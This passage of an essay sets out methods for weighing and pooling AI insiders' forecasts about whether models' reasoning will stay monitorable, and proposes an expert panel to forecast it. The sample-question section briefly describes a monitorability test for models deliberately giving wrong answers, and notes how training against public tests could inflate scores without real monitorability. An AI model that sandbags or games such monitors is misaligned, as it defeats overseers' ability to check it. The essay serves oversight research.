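The reader also has to turn the remark into a probability distribution, because "about a year" could mean several things. A natural reading is that a year is the median, so the insider thinks the event is as likely to happen before one year as after. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that as long as the event hasn't happened, its chance of happening in the next month stays the same. The probability of no event after *t* months is then 0.5^(*t*/12), which is 71% after six months, 50% after a year, 35% after 18 months and 25% after two years.

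In early December 2026, about 18 months after the prediction, most leading models' reasoning is still readable. If an insider's median was exactly right, this would happen 35% of the time. If the criterion is instead a material fall in monitorability, the event came with Astra after about 14 months. With the same median and hazard, it would take longer than that 45% of the time, so the timing was unremarkable.

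One miss is therefore weak evidence about the forecaster. Suppose the researcher thought it equally likely that the true median was one year, as the insider said, or five years. The chance of no event in 18 months is 35% if the median is one year and 81% if it is five, so after 18 months without the event, her confidence in the insider's estimate should fall from 50% to about 30%. If the insider had instead said "90% within a year", the chance of no event in 18 months would be only 3%, and her confidence should fall below 4%. The vaguer forecaster keeps more credibility after the same miss, but their forecast is less useful for planning.

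If the hazard is constant and the median wait is one year, the median remaining wait is still a year after a year with no event, so an insider could repeat "about a year" every year without contradiction. A constant hazard suits an event that could come from any of many experiments at any time, but not a design that a company is building towards, where the chance grows as the work advances. If the hazard rises in proportion to the time elapsed, with the median still at one year, the chance of no event after 18 months is 21% instead of 35%. If the insider knows of a launch planned for a particular month, nearly all the probability belongs around that month, and a long delay is strong evidence that something changed. It is therefore useful to ask insiders what they expect to cause the event as well as when they expect it.

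### Colleagues who share their information

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several insiders' predictions is valid only if the insiders reached their views independently, given the actual outcome. If ten employees of one company all gave the same prediction, multiplying ten likelihood ratios of 3 would give a combined ratio of about 59,000 and raise a probability of 20% to near certainty.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much the overlap costs. If *n* people's errors all correlate with one another at ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), together they are worth

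*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. Ten colleagues at ρ = 0.6 are worth 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. As *n* grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such colleagues would be worth less than 1.7. Two people whose errors correlate at only 0.2 are worth 2 / 1.2, which is also about 1.7. A researcher who has already spoken to one person at OpenAI would gain more from a single well-informed person elsewhere than from everyone else in the same office.

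If she applies the ratio of 3 a total of 1.6 times, the ten colleagues should move her from 20% to about 58%. This is a rough use of the formula, which Clemen and Winkler derived for numerical estimates, but 58% is much closer to the right answer than near certainty is.

A correlation of 0.6 isn't unusually high. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who used the same five pieces of information to estimate how many advertising pages the magazine would sell each year. Their estimates correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies the paper cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures are for the estimates themselves, and the correlation between the forecasters' errors could be lower, because good forecasters agree partly by being close to the truth.

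In Broomell and Budescu's model, people agree more when the pieces of evidence they use are correlated with each other, and when they weigh that evidence in similar ways. Two engineers at an AI company who never speak might look at different training runs, but if both runs use the same data and method, the engineers are looking at almost the same evidence. People with similar training and habits of thought also tend to weigh evidence similarly. Random error lowers the correlation between forecasts, so disagreement among colleagues may only mean that some of them are careless, and is not in itself a sign that they have independent knowledge.

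Rumours are the extreme case, because one employee can see a worrying result and nine others can believe it by the end of the week without having seen any evidence themselves. In the model from *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), any number of exact copies of an expert are no more accurate than one. Desk neighbours at Google made similar bets, which suggests that a reporter who confirms a story with someone who sits next to the first source may have confirmed very little.

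The overlap extends beyond a single company. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI labs and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. In the Millennium Prize forecasts, for example, many of the panellists who gave high probabilities cited Hassabis's remark, so a reader who adds his prediction to theirs counts his view more than once. Asking each source what they base their view on is an easy way to detect this double counting.

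### Four ways to combine probabilities

Insiders and outsiders sometimes give probabilities, and a reader then has to combine them into one. Suppose three people estimate the chance that most leading models' reasoning will become unreadable within a year. An OpenAI researcher says 60%, an outside evaluator says 40%, and a generalist forecaster with a long record of scored forecasts says 5%. The base rate is again 20%.

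| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (60 + 40 + 5) / 3 | 35% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of (1.5 × 0.667 × 0.053) = odds of 0.375 | 27% |
| Extremizing, away from 50% | 0.375^1.5 = odds of 0.229 | 19% |
| Extremizing, away from the base rate | 0.25 × (0.375 / 0.25)^1.5 = odds of 0.459 | 31% |
| Weighting by record, with the generalist counting three times | (60 + 40 + 3 × 5) / 5 | 23% |

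The same three forecasts give anything from 19% to 35%.

The two means differ more when someone gives an extreme probability. If the generalist said 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean of probabilities would fall only from 35% to 33%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 27% to 9%. The larger drop is better if the generalist has proof that no company plans such a change, but not if they misread the question.

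The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean of probabilities over the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. A single unreliable source can't move the ordinary mean far, and this mean is exactly right if one expert is correct, the others add nothing and the reader doesn't know which one is correct. The geometric mean of odds can also give inconsistent probabilities. In the post's example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%.

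Commenters on the post were not persuaded. One imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100, which is far too high. Another commenter replied with a case where the estimates are the same but the tenth person is better informed. Ten people estimate their chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate about one in 100 million from the sequence's length, while the tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says one in ten. An insider who disagrees with everyone else could be confused, like the lottery player, or better informed, like the person who looked up the sequence, and no formula that uses only the probabilities can show which.

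One commenter's simulation is a good argument for using the geometric mean, for insiders' forecasts in particular. The simulated experts watched the same process, but each stopped at a random time. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme probabilities, so a rule that gave extreme forecasts more influence did better. Employees who hear about a project at different stages are in much the same position. The commenter added that the geometric mean and the median have also beaten the ordinary mean on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

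Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast further from 50%, here by raising the odds to a power of 1.5. It can correct for two problems. First, *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors tend to pull an average towards 50%, because a forecast near 0% or 100% has room to err in only one direction. Second, each person holds back because they lack evidence that somebody else in the group may have. Suppose two insiders both start at 20%, and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each will say 43%, and any average of their forecasts will also be 43%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should say 69%.

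The direction of the push matters as much as its size. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%. In the table, pushing away from 50% lowers the pooled forecast to 19%, while pushing away from the base rate raises it to 31%. Pushing away from the base rate makes more sense here, since the group as a whole thinks the change is more likely than usual. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a starker example. If two experts with independent evidence both say 25%, the right conclusion is 10% if they started from 50%, but 50% if they started from 10%.

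Extremizing fails when people share their evidence, because it counts the same evidence more than once. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that shared information reduces the right amount of extremizing and can even make it right to move the average back towards the base rate. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, proved that no fixed amount is best in every case, as the right amount ranges from large for independent experts to zero for fully correlated ones. So if ten people from one AI company all say 60%, a reader's estimate should probably be about 60% or lower, but if they came from ten companies and had separate evidence, it could be well above 60%.

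Neyman and Roughgarden also calculated how much a reader can gain in the worst case from experts' forecasts of a quantity such as economic growth. They measured this gain as a share of the improvement over the base rate that someone with all the experts' evidence could make. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging and then extremizing away from a known base rate guarantees 76%. With five experts, the figures are 20%, 34% and 41%. Most of the gain over trusting one expert at random comes from averaging, and knowing the base rate adds a bit more.

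These guarantees hold only if each extra expert adds less information than the one before, and that condition can easily fail at AI companies. Suppose a company has chosen between two designs, one of which would make its model's reasoning unreadable. A researcher knows which design would do this, and an executive knows which one the company chose, but neither knows what the other knows. If each possibility is equally likely, both will honestly put the chance of unreadable reasoning at 50%. Every pooling rule in the table except one will also return 50%. The exception, extremizing away from a 20% base rate, would return a higher number for no good reason. The researcher and executive could work out the answer for certain, but only by talking to each other.

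Weighting by record is also difficult in practice. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) notes that weighted averages require data on past performance, which simple averages don't, and insiders' informal predictions supply almost none. Without a track record or a substitute for one, the combined forecast depends mostly on the reader's choice of weights. The threefold weight in the example was arbitrary, and a tenfold weight would have given 12.5% instead of 23%. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight AI expertise should get relative to forecasting expertise when the subject is human-level AI. One way to make up for the missing record is Cooke's method, which derives weights from test questions with known answers.

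The geometric mean of odds seems a sensible default for combining a few forecasts from people with different information, after a check that nobody gave an extreme number by mistake. When several forecasts come from one company, it is more important to pool those first and treat the result as little more than one opinion. In the example, this would apply if the evaluator had learned mainly from the OpenAI researcher. Combining their 60% and 40% gives 50%, and combining that with the generalist's 5% gives odds of 0.23, or 19%, compared with 27% when all three forecasts count separately.

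### How much an insider's word should count

People who want to give insiders heavy weight usually start with their private information, which raises the likelihood ratio only for events that depend on it. Sarma and colleagues note that the best evidence of how much AI is doing in AI research, such as internal productivity measures and logs of code changes, belongs to the labs. Outsiders can't use that data, however skilled they are. A researcher who has seen OpenAI's next model might deserve a ratio of 10 on a question about that model, but the ratio should be far lower on a question about "the leading models" in general.

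Insiders also give forecasts faster than a careful panel, which takes weeks to report. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys started to go out of date while it was still open. A researcher who has to decide this month may have nothing else as recent as an insider's remark. That is a good reason to listen to the remark, but its recency doesn't make it more reliable. A prediction has usually lost this advantage by the time it has passed from a conversation to a newsletter to a planning document.

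Good base rates are scarce. Nobody knows how often new model designs make reasoning unreadable, because companies have tried so few of them, and many panellists went badly wrong by relying on the slow historical rate of Millennium Prize solutions. Without a good base rate, the starting probability is less certain, so evidence can reasonably move it a long way. But the insider has no base rate either. If nobody has seen ten comparable cases, the insider's confidence rests on one or two, so the lack of history should also lower the likelihood ratio.

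The usual reason for giving insiders' forecasts little weight is that insiders have something to gain. In terms of Bayes' rule, a motive to exaggerate makes a person more likely to say the same thing if it were false, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. A motive to stay quiet usually moves the ratio further from 1, so discounting the forecasts of everyone who owns shares would sometimes make the reader's estimate less accurate.

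Vagueness is a better reason to give a forecast little weight. If an insider's words would fit nearly any outcome, as with the forecast that monitoring would get harder, the ratio is close to 1 however much the insider knows. But vagueness is often easy to reduce. If the researcher can reach the insider, asking how likely the outcome is and by when might help more than hours of interpreting the original remark. If she can't, she can at least check whether her decision changes under two or three readings of it.

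Finally, sceptics point out that insiders have no track record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Most of those predictions were informal and had vague targets, so they are a fairer comparison for a remark like "about a year" than for a claim about a model the speaker is training. Having no track record is also different from having a bad one, so someone without one should get roughly the likelihood ratio that suits similar people making similar predictions. For AI insiders that ratio has to be guessed, and exactly 1, which would mean ignoring their predictions, is a fairly extreme guess.

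### Belief and action

The researcher's decision depends on what each option is worth as well as on her probability. Suppose the finished program is worth 100 if models' reasoning stays readable and nothing if it doesn't. Switching to methods that inspect a model's internal numbers is worth 60 either way, because she would lose months of work but no longer depend on the text. Continuing is better as long as the chance of unreadable reasoning is below 40%. With these numbers, her next year of research depends on how the reporter got the quote, which she doesn't know. She should switch if the reporter asked one insider (43%) and continue if the reporter asked five and printed the worst answer (27%).

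She can avoid this uncomfortable way of choosing by looking for a third option. Suppose she continues but spends some of her time learning the internal methods. This lowers the program's value from 100 to 95 if the text stays readable, and leaves her with something worth 40 if it doesn't.

| Chance of unreadable reasoning | Continue | Continue and prepare | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 84 | 60 |
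| 27% | 73 | 80 | 60 |
| 43% | 57 | 71 | 60 |
| 70% | 30 | 57 | 60 |

Preparing is the best option at any probability between 11% and 64%. The insider's remark should raise her estimate substantially, from 20% to 43%, but both figures fall within that range, so it should hardly change what she does. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend that governments and funders look first for actions that are useful across many scenarios, and keep those that only make sense on a particular timeline separate, with clear points at which to reconsider them.

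Waiting can also carry little risk. If the chance of unreadable reasoning within a year is 43% and the hazard rate is constant, the chance that it happens in the next two months is only about 9%. If a new model is due in that time and outsiders will test how well monitors can use its reasoning, she will probably do better to wait for the results than to act on a rumour about them.

When the stakes are higher, a lower probability is enough to justify acting. Suppose a company's case that its model is safe depends on monitoring. If monitoring had stopped working without anyone noticing, an independent check would prevent a loss 200 times the cost of the check. The company should then run the check if the probability of such a failure is above 0.5%, even if it thinks the insider who raised the alarm is very probably wrong. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security policies should assume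 the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is much worse than building tests too early.

One objection to acting on low probabilities is that the same reasoning can justify almost any precaution. Money and researchers devoted to one unlikely danger aren't available for others, and it's hard to see what the work that never happened would have achieved. Acting on low probabilities can still make sense, but the objection makes their exact size important. A company that faces 50 dangers and can run only ten checks has to rank them, and it should put a danger with a 1% chance well ahead of an equally harmful one with a 0.1% chance. The ranking becomes useless if people inflate each probability to match how frightening the danger is.

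Keeping belief and action separate also keeps one person's decision from distorting other people's forecasts. Suppose the researcher drops her program at 43% because she has a good alternative, and her colleagues hear only that she dropped it. They may conclude that she knows something and drop theirs. A visitor to the lab would then meet several experts who all seem sure that monitoring is finished, all because of one anonymous remark that didn't justify even a 50% probability. She can prevent this by telling her colleagues her probability, where it came from, and why it was enough for her to switch.

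## What structured elicitation would add

When the researcher explains her probability to her colleagues, she will have to admit that she invented most of the inputs. Structured elicitation could supply many of them. Organisers write precise questions, collect private answers as probabilities or ranges, show participants how others answered, and score everyone later. Engineers began using such procedures on a large scale in the 1970s, so we have a fair amount of evidence on how well they work, though most of it comes from fields other than AI.

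### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, a facilitator sends experts a questionnaire, shows them the group's answers without names, and asks them to revise their own. This repeats for a few rounds. The experts never deal with each other directly, so a famous professor can't dominate the group. The original aim was consensus, though many organisers no longer insist on it.

The answers often converge, but they can converge on a wrong number. Suppose five experts estimate 10, 12, 15, 20 and 60, the truth is 55, and only the fifth has read the relevant report. If they see only each other's numbers, the fifth may well move towards 15. On a panel about AI models, an insider would often be like the fifth expert, with evidence the others haven't seen. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, cite reviews in which convergence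 did not necessarily improve accuracy. They think improvement probably depends on sharing the reasons behind the numbers.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private answers but lets the experts discuss them. Each expert first studies the question alone, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss what the question means and why they disagree. They then each give a second private estimate, without having to agree, and the organisers average these.

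Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested structured elicitation with questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find on one reef (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018). They randomly split 76 participants into eight groups. Before discussion, the typical group average had an error score of 0.032, against 0.042 for the median individual, so averaging alone cut the error by about a quarter. After discussion, the groups' score fell to 0.027. Their ranges were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, and did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after.

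Some of the improvement after discussion may have come from simply thinking again, and because every group had a discussion, nobody knows how much. But discussion clearly helped with misunderstandings. One participant had typed 60 instead of 0.6, another was wrong about where the reef was, and two questions were ambiguous even though the agencies that collected the data had checked them. A question about whether reasoning is "unreadable" leaves far more room for misunderstanding.

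The reef study also suggests caution about choosing panellists by reputation. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants weren't among those their colleagues had recommended. Colleagues recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women's. Hemming and colleagues compared many characteristics, so the gender difference could be partly due to chance.

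The protocol also did fairly well at forecasting world politics in the US intelligence tournament. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that it performed well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market, though some of the differences were not statistically significant.

### Cooke's classical model

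Unlike Delphi and IDEA, the classical model provides a way to decide whose forecasts should count for more. The model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, weights experts by how well they answer test questions asked alongside the real ones. As *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains, test questions are closely related to the real ones, but the organisers already know the answers or will learn them during the study. For each quantity, experts usually give a median and a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the truth.

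The organisers calculate two scores for each expert. The first, statistical accuracy, is roughly the chance that an expert whose ranges were as reliable as claimed would do at least this badly by chance. If someone's 90% ranges miss the truth on seven of ten questions, that chance is about one in 110,000. The second score rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can earn a high weight just by giving very wide ones. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, but ignore anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

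Suppose expert A scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for narrowness, B scores 0.25 and 2, and C scores 0.001 and 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.003. A and B therefore get equal weight, while C, whose ranges were the narrowest but mostly missed the true values, gets almost none. An AI researcher who sounds very sure in interviews could easily score like C.

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to calculate them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether they also help on other questions. This is hard to test because people mostly use the method when nobody will learn the true answers soon. Clemen left out one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and tested the weighted forecast on the missing one. According to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured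 expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in nine of Clemen's 14 studies. A result at least that good would occur by chance 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in an analysis of 28 studies, but not when they extended it to 40.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. Leaving out one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined forecast gives only a 32% chance to tails, the result it is then tested on. Leaving out a head lowers the forecast for heads to 32% in the same way.

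This is a good objection, particularly when there are few test questions. Colson and Cooke instead calculated weights from 80% of the test questions and checked them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42, which is substantial evidence for them despite some caveats. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers, and both use his own combined score to compare the weights. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones and won because their ranges were narrower.

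The benefit is smaller than Cooke and colleagues report. Taking the median of a performance-weighted forecast reduced error by 39% compared with averaging the experts' best guesses. They give the reduction as 65%, but their calculation shows that the simple average's errors were typically 1.65 times as large, which is a 39% reduction. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights already reduced error by 32%, so the performance weights removed only about 12% of the remaining error. Even 12% is probably an overestimate, because this comparison seems to have used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

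Asking for ranges therefore matters more than choosing weights. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their central estimates was 533, but when the analysts combined the full ranges and then took the median, they got close to the true figure of 200.

### Markets and reciprocal scoring

A company could also let its staff bet on these questions, as Google did with launch dates and Ford with car sales. In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, Atanasov (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But teams that stated probabilities beat the markets once the organisers used better methods to combine their forecasts, for example by giving more weight to recent forecasts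 and to people with good records.

Few people at an AI company know enough about a given model to trade on it, so the type of market matters. In an ordinary market, a trader has to wait for somebody to take the other side, whereas a logarithmic scoring market uses a program that always offers a price and adjusts it after each trade. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found logarithmic scoring markets more accurate, especially on questions that attracted little trading, so they would probably suit a group of a dozen engineers better.

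Both markets and probability scores depend on someone eventually learning the answer. Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters even when the answer will come very late or never. The organisers form two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If the groups can't communicate, studying the evidence is usually the best way to predict what a careful group will say, so forecasters have a reason to do it. The method is newer than the others and has been tested far less.

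Reciprocal scoring suits insiders badly, though. Suppose an OpenAI employee knows about an unannounced design and puts the chance of unreadable reasoning at 80%, but expects a group of outsiders to say 30%. The employee would score best by answering 30%, which hides the information the panel wanted. The method would work better for questions on which everyone has the same public evidence, such as how useful chain-of-thought monitoring will have proved by 2040.

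### A panel on readable reasoning

Someone could set up a panel on the question the researcher cares about. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, so a university or a forecasting nonprofit would be a better host than an AI company.

The panel could start with 12 staff, four each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company's four might include people who work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and monitoring, plus an experienced engineer with no role in the next model. If colleagues' errors correlate at 0.6, four people from one company provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Three groups of four from different companies could provide as much as 4.3, compared with 1.6 for 12 people from a single company. Eight outside evaluators and eight superforecasters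 would form separate groups, so that readers could compare the groups' forecasts.

Small groups are enough for this. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did as well as the full group of 58 who finished. About a quarter of the participants dropped out after the first round. If the same share dropped out here, the panel would still have nine staff, six evaluators and six superforecasters.

Panellists would use code names, and only the host would know who they were. Their employers would never see individual answers. The host would publish one median and range for all company staff together, because a separate figure for four people at OpenAI could reveal what one of them thinks or what OpenAI is planning.

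If the first survey took place in January 2027, the 6-, 12- and 24-month deadlines would be 30 June 2027, 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028. Panellists would also answer about ten test questions that resolve within weeks. DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies release models whose reasoning anyone can read, so the host could run these tests itself on the newest one:

- What share of its reasoning on 200 fixed science questions will be in a non-Latin script?
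- How often will it obey an instruction to write its reasoning in lowercase letters?
- What average legibility grade will an AI grader give it on Google DeepMind's scale from 0 to 4?

Nobody should get test questions about their own employer's models, since someone who has already seen the results would look like a brilliant forecaster.

Ten questions would be enough to catch serious overconfidence. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has a 74% chance of capturing at least nine of the ten answers. If the ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, that chance falls to about 5%. Because the benefit of weighting forecasters by performance is disputed, the host should also publish the results with equal weights.

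### Four sample questions

The main questions need measures that somebody already publishes. The clearest one for monitorability is in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the technical paper on the tests that OpenAI released in December 2025. The paper multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

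| Measure | Question for each deadline | How the host would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitorability score | Will OpenAI's most capable released model score at least 0.10 below GPT-6 Astra? | OpenAI's published results, with the same tests, monitor, reasoning effort and filtering rule for both models |
| Human readability ratings | Will the best released models of at least two of the three companies average below 2 on the scale from 0 to 4? | Three trained readers grade 100 reasoning texts per model, including ones that led to wrong answers |
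| Task length without written reasoning | What will be the longest 50% time horizon of any released model? | Redwood Research's method, on the same 43 benchmarks |
| Architecture disclosure | Will OpenAI confirm that a released model does more than twice as many steps in a row per token as GPT-4? | A company document or a named executive's statement; anonymous reports don't count |

Panellists would give a probability for each yes-or-no question and a range for the time horizon. Anyone whose range is far from the trend of annual doubling would need to give a reason.

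The first question needs such detailed conditions because the tests change. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a monitor could spot a model deliberately giving wrong answers. The score seemed to fall late in a training run because the model had almost stopped failing on purpose, and the monitor was marked down for not finding a motive behind ordinary mistakes. Under a stricter rule for choosing cases, too few remained to report a score. A forecast of a fall would have been right under the original rule and impossible to score under the stricter one. The reef study had a similar problem when an agency changed how it recorded stranded turtles during the survey, so that question could never be scored.

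OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability scores for new frontier reasoning models, but only as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It could therefore stop publishing just when the scores became most worrying. The host should treat missing results as a separate outcome and ask forecasters for its probability too.

The readability question depends on access, because the three companies hide their models' raw reasoning. An outside evaluator with permission to read it could hire the readers and release only the averages. If a company refused, the host could ask about open models instead, though the researcher with the half-built program would learn less from the answer. The architecture question measures what OpenAI admits, so a "no" could mean that no such model exists or that the company has not disclosed it.

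Some questions should be conditional on what companies decide. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. The panel could ask for the chance of a 0.10 fall in monitorability by the end of 2027 if OpenAI confirms a deeper design by then, and the chance if it doesn't. Suppose the answers are 70% and 20%, and the chance that OpenAI confirms a deeper design is 40%. The overall chance of the fall is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. If OpenAI later confirms the design, the researcher can use the 70% estimate without waiting for another survey.

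A second pair could cover whether a company announces that it has started to reward readable reasoning in training. Panellists would forecast both the readability rating and the monitorability score, since readability might rise while monitorability fell. The host would score only the forecasts whose condition came true.

The design wouldn't account for the whole gap between 70% and 20%. If OpenAI releases deeper designs only when its own tests look good, the 70% already reflects that caution, and a less careful company might do worse with the same design.

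### Whether companies would allow it

Confidentiality is the most serious obstacle. An employee who knows that a deeper design is coming can't honestly answer the architecture question without using a secret, and a sudden jump in the published median could reveal it. Conditional questions avoid much of this problem, because the same employee can say how a deeper design would affect monitoring without saying whether OpenAI is building one, and outsiders can estimate how likely OpenAI is to build it. The host could also delay publishing the staff forecasts for three months, although some would be out of date by then.

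Discussion is harder to protect. In their paper on performance weights and discussion, Hanea and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their results hold when group members guard information or seek status. Staff of rival AI companies may do both. The discussion would probably have to be in writing and limited to public evidence, so the panel would lose some of the benefit IDEA is supposed to provide.

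Recruitment could fail too. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, and 58 (19%) finished. At that rate, getting nine company staff to finish would take about 47 invitations, and probably more, since lab staff were unusually reluctant to join the LEAP panel. A company could get enough participants by telling a few people to take part, but it might choose people whose views it liked.

Money is a smaller problem. The reef study needed only a conference call, email, forms and ordinary statistics. Paying 28 panellists LEAP's rate of $2,000 a year would cost $56,000, plus the salaries of the people running the panel. Cooke and colleagues say most of the effort usually goes into writing clear questions, and the hardest part is finding analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it. The companies might well object more to losing several days of their engineers' time than to paying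 for the panel.

The forecasts would quickly become outdated. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so the time-horizon question might stop being useful before its last deadline. The host could prepare harder tasks in advance and specify when they would replace the old ones. It should also repeat the survey every three months and after any major release. The reef study took five weeks, but Hemming and colleagues think the same work could be done in a two-day workshop.

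Publishing a forecast may change what happens. The bets at Google seem to have prompted a useful response, but a company that reads a forecast that legible reasoning will probably disappear may stop trying to preserve it. It would help to ask panellists whether they are assuming any new effort to prevent the change, and to record what the companies did after each survey.

A company could also raise its readability ratings just by training its models to write pleasant English. The monitorability score is harder to inflate this way. When Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in ways meant to make their reasoning less informative, the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* detected the damage. But these were simple attempts, and a company that trained against the public tests for long enough might do well on them without its models being any easier to monitor. The host should keep some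 tests private and treat rising readability with falling monitorability as a warning.

### AI forecasts as a cheap baseline

AI systems could answer all of the same questions every day for very little money. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several were level with superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, and 17 AI entries were ahead of them on an early ranking for questions based on data series such as economic statistics. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning.

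Those benchmark questions are easier for an AI than the panel's would be. Economic series go back decades, and questions from prediction platforms come with other people's forecasts and arguments. Published monitorability scores cover only a few models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, AI systems also needed base rates to predict the effects of training data. And no AI forecaster can use a company's unannounced plans unless somebody leaks them.

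An AI forecaster that knows only public information provides a baseline for judging what company staff gain from private knowledge. If staff say 60% and a good AI forecaster says 25%, the gap roughly reflects the staff's private knowledge plus any biases they share. Scoring both sets of forecasts over time will show which accounts for more of the gap. If the staff have done no better than the AI after two years, their access evidently isn't helping on these questions. The host could also use the AI forecasts to decide when to run another survey, for example when a forecast moves by more than ten percentage points in a week.

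### Shared blind spots and new designs

A panel like this would fix most of what made the OpenAI researcher's remark hard to use. Panellists would have to give numbers and dates, the host would publish the whole group's answers instead of the most alarming one, and each panellist would build a track record. A panel would do much less about mistakes that all its members make, like those of the experts in METR's coding trial, and discussion might not correct them either. In the reef study, people who revised their best estimates usually improved them, but the typical participant changed only three of 13.

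New designs are also a problem for the test questions. Someone who is good at predicting how the next DeepSeek model will write has shown that they understand current models, but they may have no special insight into the first model that does most of its thinking without writing. Nobody can make test questions about such a model before it exists, so Cooke's weights would favour the people who best understood the old designs.

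The organisers also have to think of the right questions. In mid-2025 they would probably have asked whether models' reasoning would turn into gibberish, as the OpenAI researcher seems to have expected, but they might not have asked how much a model could do without writing anything down. Panellists would have given well-calibrated answers about gibberish, and the decline with Astra would still have come as a surprise. Each survey should therefore end by asking panellists what the organisers forgot to ask, and the organisers should turn the best answers into questions for the next survey.
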